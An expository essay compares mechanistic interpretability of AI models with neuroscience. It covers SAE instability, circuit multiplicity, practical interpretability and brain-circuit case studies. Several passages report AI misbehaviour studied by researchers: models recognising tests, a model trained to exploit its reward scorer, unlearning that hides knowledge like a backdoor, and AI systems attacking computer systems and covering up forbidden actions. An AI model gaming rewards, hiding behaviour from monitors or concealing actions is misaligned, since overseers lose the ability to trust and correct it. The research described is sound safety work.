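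We can choose only by adding an assumption, such as sparsity, which favours descriptions that use few features at once. A common type of sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of the feature strengths. For the point (2, 2), this sum is 4 with the usual axes and 2.83 with the tilted ones, so sparsity favours the tilted axes. For (2, 0), the sums are 2 and 2.83, so it favours the usual axes. If a model's activity is spread evenly in all directions, the average penalty is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes. Sparsity then gives no basis for choosing between them, and the result may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

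In a brain, physical limits can favour one set of axes. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy. Suppose two variables x and y vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. If one neuron fires at 1 + x and another at 1 + y, their average total rate is 2. If they instead encode (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, each needs a baseline of √2 to avoid negative rates, and the average total rises to 2.83. Separate neurons for x and y therefore use less energy. This advantage disappears if the possible values of x and y fill a disc instead of a square, because every direction then needs the same baseline.

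The need to save energy affects the brain itself, but the sparsity penalty affects only the SAE that a researcher trains on the model. Unlike the model's own neurons, the SAE's axes are therefore evidence about the model only if the model's activity has the sparse structure that researchers assume when they train the SAE.

### How far sparse autoencoders agree

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs of a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, even though the matches didn't have to be exact. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that activates it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its counterpart in the other run. That allows an angle of up to about 46°. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so a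 match at this threshold is unlikely to be chance.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two SAEs shared 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

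*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a possible explanation for some of the disagreement. The team trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. To see why features might not recur, the team made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs could find the same plane but use different axes within it. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same subspace, though the artificial data can't show that this explains all of them.

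The amount of agreement also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M that kept a fixed number of features active on each token, and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in all three runs:

| Features active per token | Features active often enough to study | Stable features, as a share of all features |
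|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The fall to 3.4% is less dramatic than it looks, because most features in that SAE were almost never active. Among the more active features, about 16% were stable. Stability also rose with longer training. Counting only features that recurred in every run or in none, 15% recurred after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. But longer training may not remove all the disagreement between runs, since the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 study levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

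Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable across runs than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose axes. Matched features were usually active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. This suggests that most of the matches were genuine and didn't arise only because another run is bound to have some direction near a crowded feature.

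A more stable SAE can also describe the model less well. In the GPT-2 study, an older type of SAE had 0.3% unstable features but accounted for 83% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 89% for the main type. Stability is still informative, because it largely disappeared when the team trained SAEs on a random network, while high-scoring descriptions did not.

### Many circuits in one network

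Circuits have the same problem. For example, several algorithms compute exclusive-or (a or b, but not both). A network could compute "a or b" and "a and b", then check that only the first is true. Or it could compute "a without b" and "b without a", then check whether either is true. Both methods always give the same output, through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough to test every possible subnetwork, and 85 gave perfect answers on their own. Each of these had, on average, about 536 interpretations, or ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that fitted their activity. The team also started with two algorithms and used the interchange interventions described earlier to look for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 perfect matches, including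 some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number.

Some of these circuits are compatible, because a network may contain two parts that can each perform the task, like the equal signals in the earlier max(A, B) example. Testing a subnetwork on its own can't show whether the full network depends on it. But redundancy between subnetworks doesn't explain why a single subnetwork can have hundreds of interpretations.

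Nobody can test every subnetwork of a language model, so researchers can instead repeat a search and compare the circuits it finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports large differences between circuits for the same task, but allows that they may share a stable core. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices such as the prompts, ablation method and success measure. The resulting circuits differed from one another, but less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on the paper's instability measure).

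### Marr's three levels

If the parts in an explanation keep changing, perhaps the explanation is at the wrong level. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A mechanical cash register and an electronic one both add up prices. They may both do it digit by digit, carrying the tens, though one uses gears and the other a chip.

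Hu and colleagues, citing Marr, argue that an explanation may be stable at a higher level while the parts below it change. One of their examples is a 2024 study in which Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models through training and across model sizes. The circuits' components changed, but their algorithms stayed much the same.

The levels are harder to separate in a neural network than in a cash register because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. We can also always get agreement by choosing an extreme level. At the top, "it adds" describes every network that adds correctly. At the bottom, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete record of the network's calculations on an input always explains its output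 but is neither concise nor illuminating.

### When a higher level finds something shared

A higher-level description captures a real invariant if the lower-level differences don't affect what the explanation is about. The shared description should also be falsifiable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a claim of this kind. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the models should continue with D, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they found looked different for rare and common tokens.

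If the models used different mechanisms to copy rare and common tokens, a circuit found with rare tokens should work best on rare tokens. The team found no reliable evidence of this. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The team then trained small transformers on a task with two rules, which the models handled with different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could therefore have found evidence against a single copying mechanism, although they would have missed very small differences or differences within a component.

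Other circuits for one task seem to involve different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Each circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, and in some pairs neither did. If researchers described both circuits as "the circuit for choosing the name", their explanations would agree only because the description left out the difference.

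Explanations can also agree because they pick out parts that many tasks need. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task, but removing such a circuit damaged other tasks as much as its own. Circuits made of neurons mostly affected their own task, but shared few neurons from one example to the next.

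Modular addition is a harder case because a higher-level description reveals some things and leaves out others. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Small networks learn to place numbers around circles, with a different spacing, or frequency, for each circle. Researchers had described two ways the networks then add. "Clock" networks add the angles of the two numbers, while "pizza" networks average their positions.

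In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both types of network carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of possible answers, and combining neurons with different frequencies narrows the answer to one number. Similarly, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. They predicted from this account that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the prediction held for both types.

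This is a discovery about what the networks share, but it leaves out a difference that could matter. If two numbers are at angles α and β on a circle of radius 1, the average of their positions is |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. When the numbers are opposite each other, the average is at the centre and contains no information about their sum. Adding the angles avoids this problem. The abstract algorithm helps explain why networks need so few frequencies, but predicting which sums are most at risk of error requires the lower-level description.

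The most extreme example is the unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match random networks to an algorithm. If a description fits networks that have learned nothing, we can't use it to determine what a trained network has learned.

### One explanation or several useful ones

One response is to demand methods that give a single answer. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when researchers change some of the examples they used to find it. In the GPT-2 study, the team built new SAEs from features that recurred in many runs, and these were more stable and reconstructed the activity at least as well. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts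 it leaves out.

A single answer can still be wrong. A method that reported the same circuit for every model would be perfectly stable and completely uninformative.

The other response is to accept several explanations and judge them by their usefulness. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, whichever is more convenient, because both give the same predictions.

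Choosing between explanations by convenience is reasonable only when they predict the same result for every possible experiment, as the two sets of axes do. The two accounts of how a network adds three numbers predict the same outputs but different results after an intervention, so researchers should test them instead of keeping both.

Some claims about safety need more than a useful description of the model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features would let researchers verify that it will never lie. But if a third of the features in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, failing to find a feature for lying in a single dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none. A researcher who only wants to make a model more polite can use any direction that reliably does so, even if another SAE would divide the activity differently.

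## Prediction, control and repair as tests of understanding

Researchers who choose between explanations by how useful they are have to say what the explanations should be useful for. Possible uses include predicting what a system will do in a new case, controlling it by changing its behaviour in a way we choose, and repairing it by finding out why it went wrong and fixing it. Someone who understands a system can often do all three, but people have also done each of them without understanding the system.

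Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records showing that they recur in a cycle of about 18 years, without needing a theory of why the Moon goes dark. Surgeons can reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses into a deep part of the brain, though researchers still disagree about how this works. Anyone with enough spare parts can repair a machine by swapping them in until it runs.

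Control can also be crude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) how the company amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. The model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge, but weak evidence about what the feature normally does.

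Predictions are more informative when they are about interventions. For example, the two accounts of how a network adds three numbers differ only in what they predict when someone changes the intermediate sum.

### Fixing a radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made the best-known argument for repair as a test in a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists studying radios as they study cells. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. They would name any part whose removal silenced the radio and write many papers about it. If a radio had a burnt-out part, they might find it by comparing the radio with a working one, and replace it.

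But a radio can also fail because someone has tuned a part wrongly. Every part is then present, intact and correctly connected, so a catalogue of parts doesn't help. An engineer can still repair the radio because engineers describe circuits with quantities. For example, a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C select the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

If the radio is tuned 10% too low, C is about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times its correct value, and the engineer knows to reduce it by 19%. Lazebnik concluded that biologists needed a similarly precise language.

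Engineers have an advantage over Lazebnik's biologists because other engineers designed the radio from standard parts. But his point about tuning applies especially well to AI models. A model misbehaves because its weights have the wrong values, not because a part has burnt out. Developers can adjust the weights without diagnosing the problem, by fine-tuning the model on examples of good behaviour until it behaves better.

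Repairs of this kind may leave the fault in place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although the models did worse on test questions, as intended. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the repair had worked.

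### Models that predict the brain

Neuroscientists disagree about how much prediction is worth, because artificial networks have become good at predicting brain activity. Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching action films. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* reports that this "digital twin" can predict how the neurons will respond to entirely new images. A larger model, TRIBE v2, predicts fMRI responses to films, podcasts and text. It draws on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. Both are foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then used for many purposes.

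The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in this approach. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. It might need to, because an animal's movements change what it sees next, and a model that only predicts brain activity from films leaves this out.

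Supporters of large-scale prediction think it will lead to understanding, or at least should come first. Dan Yamins at Stanford expects foundation models of the human brain to transform neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*, Eva Dyer and Blake Richards call for shared archives of neural data and large computing resources. The "bitter lesson" is computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use a lot of computing power have tended to beat methods built on human insight. Ellie Pavlick at Brown University also expects the field to be transformed by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own data. But The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) adds that scientists first need to understand the models'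 mechanisms better.

Tatiana Engel is more sceptical because she found that what an algorithm learns from brain data may not match how the brain works, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*. In 2020 Mikhail Genkin and Engel fitted flexible models to simulated neural activity whose true dynamics they knew. Many of the models predicted the data equally well but had the wrong dynamics, so choosing the best predictor did not reliably identify the true ones. They identified the true dynamics more reliably by fitting models to two separate samples of the data and keeping the features that appeared in both.

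The best argument for building a predictive model is that it can also be a tool for experiments. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial network to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex. They then adjusted an image's pixels step by step to raise the predicted response of a chosen recording site. When they showed the monkeys these images, the sites responded about 40% more strongly on average than they had to natural images. The team also tried to raise one site's response while keeping the responses of its neighbours low, with partial success.

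This is a demanding test, because the images looked unlike anything in the data the team had used to fit the model. But the model that passed it is a network nobody fully understands, and whether it helps to explain V4 depends on what researchers do with it next. In the same year, Edgar Walker, Tolias and colleagues used a similar method in mouse V1 and found that many neurons preferred corners, checkerboards and other complex patterns to the simple stripes of the standard account. Their model was also opaque, but it led to a discovery that a person can state in a sentence and test without the model.

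Bence Ölveczky, whose laboratory did the experiments on silencing and destroying brain areas in zebra finches and rats, doubts that researchers will always find such sentences. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), he recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how finches sing. He could follow the signals from one cell type or brain area to the next, and so break a complicated computation into a sequence of simple ones. His later work on the cortex did not yield the same kind of step-by-step account. He argues that explaining complex behaviours may require new methods and perhaps a new idea of what "understanding" means.

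The retina and the song circuit may have been unusually favourable cases, since signals pass through their specialised stages in a fairly clear order, so a method's success there is weak evidence that it will work on the cortex. But the lack of a mechanistic explanation of the cortex so far does little to show that there isn't one. If researchers adopt a looser idea of understanding, they will need some way to find out when they have not understood something, and testing their predictions of the results of new interventions would still be a reasonable one.

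### Practical targets in AI

In the last two years, AI researchers have moved from trying to explain whole models towards solving particular problems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a long-term aim of giving a model something like a brain scan that would probably reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's more ambitious goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

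It is hard to tell whether anyone has met this goal, because nobody can count the problems they have missed. We can estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count animals and software engineers use to count bugs. Suppose one audit of a model finds 12 problems, an independent audit finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second audit found half of the problems on the first list, so we might guess that its 10 problems are half of the total, which would then be 20. The two audits together found 16, leaving about 4 that both missed. But if some problems are hard for both audits to find, the true total is higher, and deliberate deception may well be one of these problems.

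Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction after testing its methods on practical tasks. In March 2025 the team reported an attempt to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Simple probes on the model's ordinary activity detected them almost perfectly, even kinds absent from the probes' training data. Probes that used a few SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. In December, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which measures progress by results on concrete problems.

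Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little while the team judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activity, and much more once it asked what it could do with them. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

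His main example of a useful result also comes from a very simple method, which requires neither a list of the model's features nor a circuit. Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour found almost none in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted the model's activity on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user" from its activity on one such as "you're in a test", and used the difference to make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. They could then run the tests again.

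SAEs are still used for the job Nanda thinks they do well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for investigating worrying conversations, but even a short transcript can activate thousands of features, many of them about syntax or particular words. The team therefore tried averaging the activity over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary features were mostly about numbers, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with them, compared with 95% with the ordinary features.

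In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also shifted its priorities, from fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work likely to affect safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

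### Decisions and failed predictions

Two position papers from May 2026 propose standards for this kind of work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge a finding by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. They count an action only if people would not have taken it without the finding. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. A claim that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

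Orgad and colleagues also want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which are often hard to outperform. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison of ways to make a model talk about a chosen concept, prompting did better than every method that altered the model's activity. Interpretability has had successes by this standard too. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from a game-playing AI and taught them to strong human players. This was a good test of an explanation because the players had to apply the concepts themselves in positions they had not seen.

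*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and connects each requirement to a use. Developers can fix a fault reliably only if the claim about its cause could have been shown to be wrong. They can detect hidden faults only if the method finds the same mechanism each time. They can anticipate failures only if the explanation holds for untested inputs. Lee and colleagues think many current claims about features don't meet these requirements, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones.

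One of their examples shows why a wrong label leads to a wrong repair. Suppose that in a translation model's training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish "el doctor" is active for all of them, so it might respond to doctors or to men. Suppressing it could reduce a bias if it responds to doctors, but could make the model mistranslate "the doctor is a man" if it responds to men. Researchers can find out which it is before they change anything by testing sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

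Repair works best where people have built the explanation into the model. Lee and colleagues cite a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays by first predicting concepts that doctors recognise. When experts corrected a mistaken concept, the final grades improved significantly. But experts have to choose and label the concepts in advance, and the concepts may not transfer to another task.

### Looking for planted behaviours

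Audits of deliberately flawed models avoid the problem of counting unknown faults, because the people who set up the audit know what the flaw is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, some of them with the help of SAEs. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

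Later tests made the comparison more directly. AuditBench (2026) assembled 56 models with planted behaviours and gave an AI investigator different sets of tools for finding them. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model in varied ways. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator, perhaps because it had trouble using their output.

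*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a tool that outputs ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activity vector in writing, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. AI auditors given these descriptions beat the baselines on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and they could succeed even without the model's training data. The method also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so.

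However, the training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, so the first model could invent plausible details, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself. The team checked its main examples with other methods, and an auditor who relied on a description would need to do the same.

Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study used single neurons, which need no extra training. When a model had acquired a behaviour through fine-tuning, they compared each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with good labelled examples should probably train a classifier, while one looking for a problem it has no examples of might start with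 neurons. Tigges and colleagues used prediction and control on a smaller scale, for one neuron at a time, in the tests of neuron descriptions discussed earlier.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's activity, so researchers can often tell what the fine-tuning was about even when the model is processing unrelated text. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such trace, and researchers may have no clean earlier version of the model for comparison. These benchmarks are therefore better for comparing tools than for showing that a tool would find a real problem.

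### Shallow methods and new cases

Judging methods by their usefulness could favour shallow ones that stop working when conditions change. By the end of the eighteenth century, for example, the Royal Navy was preventing scurvy with lemon juice, although nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on a polar expedition in 1875. The navy had no theory from which it could have predicted that limes would work less well. Similarly, a direction that stops one model from recognising tests could fail in the next model, and the developers might see only that the model behaved well in tests.

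Nanda replies that researchers without practical tests easily fool themselves, so a deep theory may be wrong without anyone finding out. He wants them to choose tasks that resemble the future problems they care about, rather than optimise for whatever works today. He still leaves room for curiosity, with a check after about two weeks on whether it has led to something testable. Orgad and colleagues also defend exploratory work, and their checklist includes whether a method keeps working in other settings and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

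This reply is convincing for problems that researchers can sample. If a filter for harmful requests works on many new kinds of request, its users don't need to know why. The reply is weaker for problems that can't be sampled in advance, such as how a more capable model will behave when it has strong evidence that it isn't being monitored. Researchers then have to extrapolate from good results on earlier models, and they can justify doing so only if they have some reason to think that whatever made the method work is still present in the new model. Knowing the mechanism could give them that reason, just as a navy that knew about vitamin C would have known to test its limes for it.

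## How far brains and AI models can be compared

Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer than interpretability researchers have, so their difficulties are a reason to worry about interpretability. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Neuroscientists looked for stable neural codes and failed to find them.
2. They failed because of what they accepted as an explanation, and not only because their data were poor.
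3. Interpretability researchers accept the same kinds of explanation.
4. AI models resemble brains in the respects that matter.

Therefore, interpretability risks failing in the same way.

### Codes that researchers did find

The search for stable neural codes has had some success. Neurons in the bat hippocampus and rat motor cortex can keep their tuning for weeks, and researchers have worked out how neurons in a few circuits compute what they represent.

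One of these circuits is in the retina, where some ganglion cells fire when an image moves in one direction and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite direction. According to *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, researchers described such cells in rabbits about 60 years ago but long failed to find them in primates. The selectivity depends on starburst cells, whose branches radiate from the cell's centre. Each branch responds more to motion towards its tip than to motion towards the centre, and it inhibits the ganglion cells it contacts.

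Suppose a ganglion cell responds most to rightward motion. A starburst cell on its right reaches it with a branch that points left. This branch inhibits the ganglion cell strongly when motion runs outward along it, to the left, and much less when motion runs inward, to the right. Most of the ganglion cell's inhibitory contacts should therefore come from starburst cells on its right. Kevin Briggman and colleagues found this arrangement in 2011 by reconstructing the wiring with an electron microscope. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* reports that about 90% of the large contacts came from the predicted side. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* reports that destroying the starburst cells in mice and rabbits eliminated the ganglion cells' direction selectivity and a reflex that makes the animals' eyes follow a moving scene.

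Even this explanation is incomplete. In *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019) made the starburst branches respond equally to both directions, and the ganglion cells remained selective. A second mechanism, based on the relative timing of excitation and inhibition, was enough to maintain this selectivity. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* describes several competing accounts of how the branches become directional.

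### The fly's compass

The compass in a fruit fly's brain is a more impressive success, because theorists described how such a circuit could work 20 years before anyone saw one. They were trying to explain head-direction cells in rats, each of which fires only when the rat's head points in a particular direction. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) proposed that these cells behave as if arranged in a ring. Cells with similar preferred directions excite one another and cells with dissimilar ones inhibit one another, so activity settles into a single "bump" whose position represents the animal's heading. A second group of cells moves the bump when the animal turns.

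In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump of activity in flies, in neurons that physically form a ring. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned and persisted in the dark. *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Singer, 2017) quotes Jayaraman calling the design "like a theorist's dream".

Observing the bump could not show whether the ring maintained it or copied a signal from elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* by using light to create a second bump. The original bump disappeared. When the team switched off the light, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually to neighbouring positions, as the ring model predicts.

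The team also tested two versions of the model. In one, the connection between cells with preferred directions θ₁ and θ₂ has a strength of

k cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − c

If k is 4 and c is 1, cells 90° apart inhibit each other with a strength of 1, and cells 180° apart with a strength of 5, so it should take more light to move the bump to the opposite side of the ring than to move it a quarter of the way. In the second version, cells excite only their near neighbours and inhibit all the rest equally, so the distance should not matter. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the light needed for the two distances, and the amount of input needed also matched the second version.

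In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017), Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues identified the neurons that move the bump. These neurons form two groups, one more active during left turns and the other during right turns, and the two groups' connections to the ring are shifted slightly in opposite directions. Blocking their output showed that the compass neurons' activity depends on them. In 2018, Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues silenced the compass neurons. The flies could still fly towards an artificial sun but could no longer hold a course at another angle to it, which is good evidence that the rest of the brain uses the compass.

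Work on the fly also corrected the assumption that a ring needs a very large number of neurons to represent direction smoothly. Theorists had expected the bump in a small ring to get stuck at a few positions, but Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found no sign of this in the flies they recorded, even though the fly's ring is small. They then proved that even a ring of six neurons can hold any direction if its connections have exactly the right strengths, though small rings are more sensitive to noise.

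The ring in such a circuit is stable, but the direction each cell represents can change. Noorman and colleagues note that head-direction cells in mammals change their preferred directions together when the animal moves to a different setting. A researcher who labelled one of these cells "north" could be wrong in the next room, even though the cells would still work as a compass.

### Brain-computer interfaces and what the successes share

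The practical success of brain-computer interfaces depends less on explaining how the brain works. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. A decoder connected to 256 electrodes in his brain turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97.5% of the words correct, and the team kept updating the decoder over the several months he used it.

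This shows that the electrodes picked up reliable information about words, but it reveals little about how the brain produces speech. *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* reaches a similar conclusion about an experiment in which monkeys controlled a device first with a pole and then with their brain activity. Comparing the neurons' tuning in the two conditions suggested only a rough and incomplete hypothesis about how the brain is organised.

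In all these cases, researchers knew which variable they were looking for and could check their answer against something outside the brain, such as the motion of an image, the fly's heading or the words the man was trying to say. The retina and the fly's compass also contain recognisable cell types that recur from animal to animal, and their wiring is closely related to the variable, so researchers could predict what a particular cell type should do and test the prediction by silencing or stimulating it.

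Much of the cortex lacks these advantages. A more accurate first premise is that neuroscientists have not found fixed meanings for most single neurons in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex, where neurons respond to mixtures of many variables.

### A computer chip as a test of neuroscience

The ideal test of whether poor data or poor standards caused the difficulty would apply neuroscience's methods to a system with perfect data and a known explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They had its complete wiring and a simulation that recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors. The "behaviours" they simulated were the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

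Engineers explain such a chip at several levels. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard analyses would lead to this description.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one (the published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors).

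The 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that have nothing to do with a particular game. If Donkey Kong happened to be the only one of the three games that used a certain operation while starting up, a researcher might call a transistor for that operation a "Donkey Kong transistor". Testing a fourth game could show that the label was wrong.

The other analyses also gave results that looked like findings about brains:

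| Analysis | Result | Why it didn't explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown did not directly control brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the group, as in real neurons | Very simple interactions produced the same pattern |
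| Average activity of each area | Rhythms that resembled brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Using one area's past activity to predict another's | Several real influences between areas | It missed other real influences and reported a false one |
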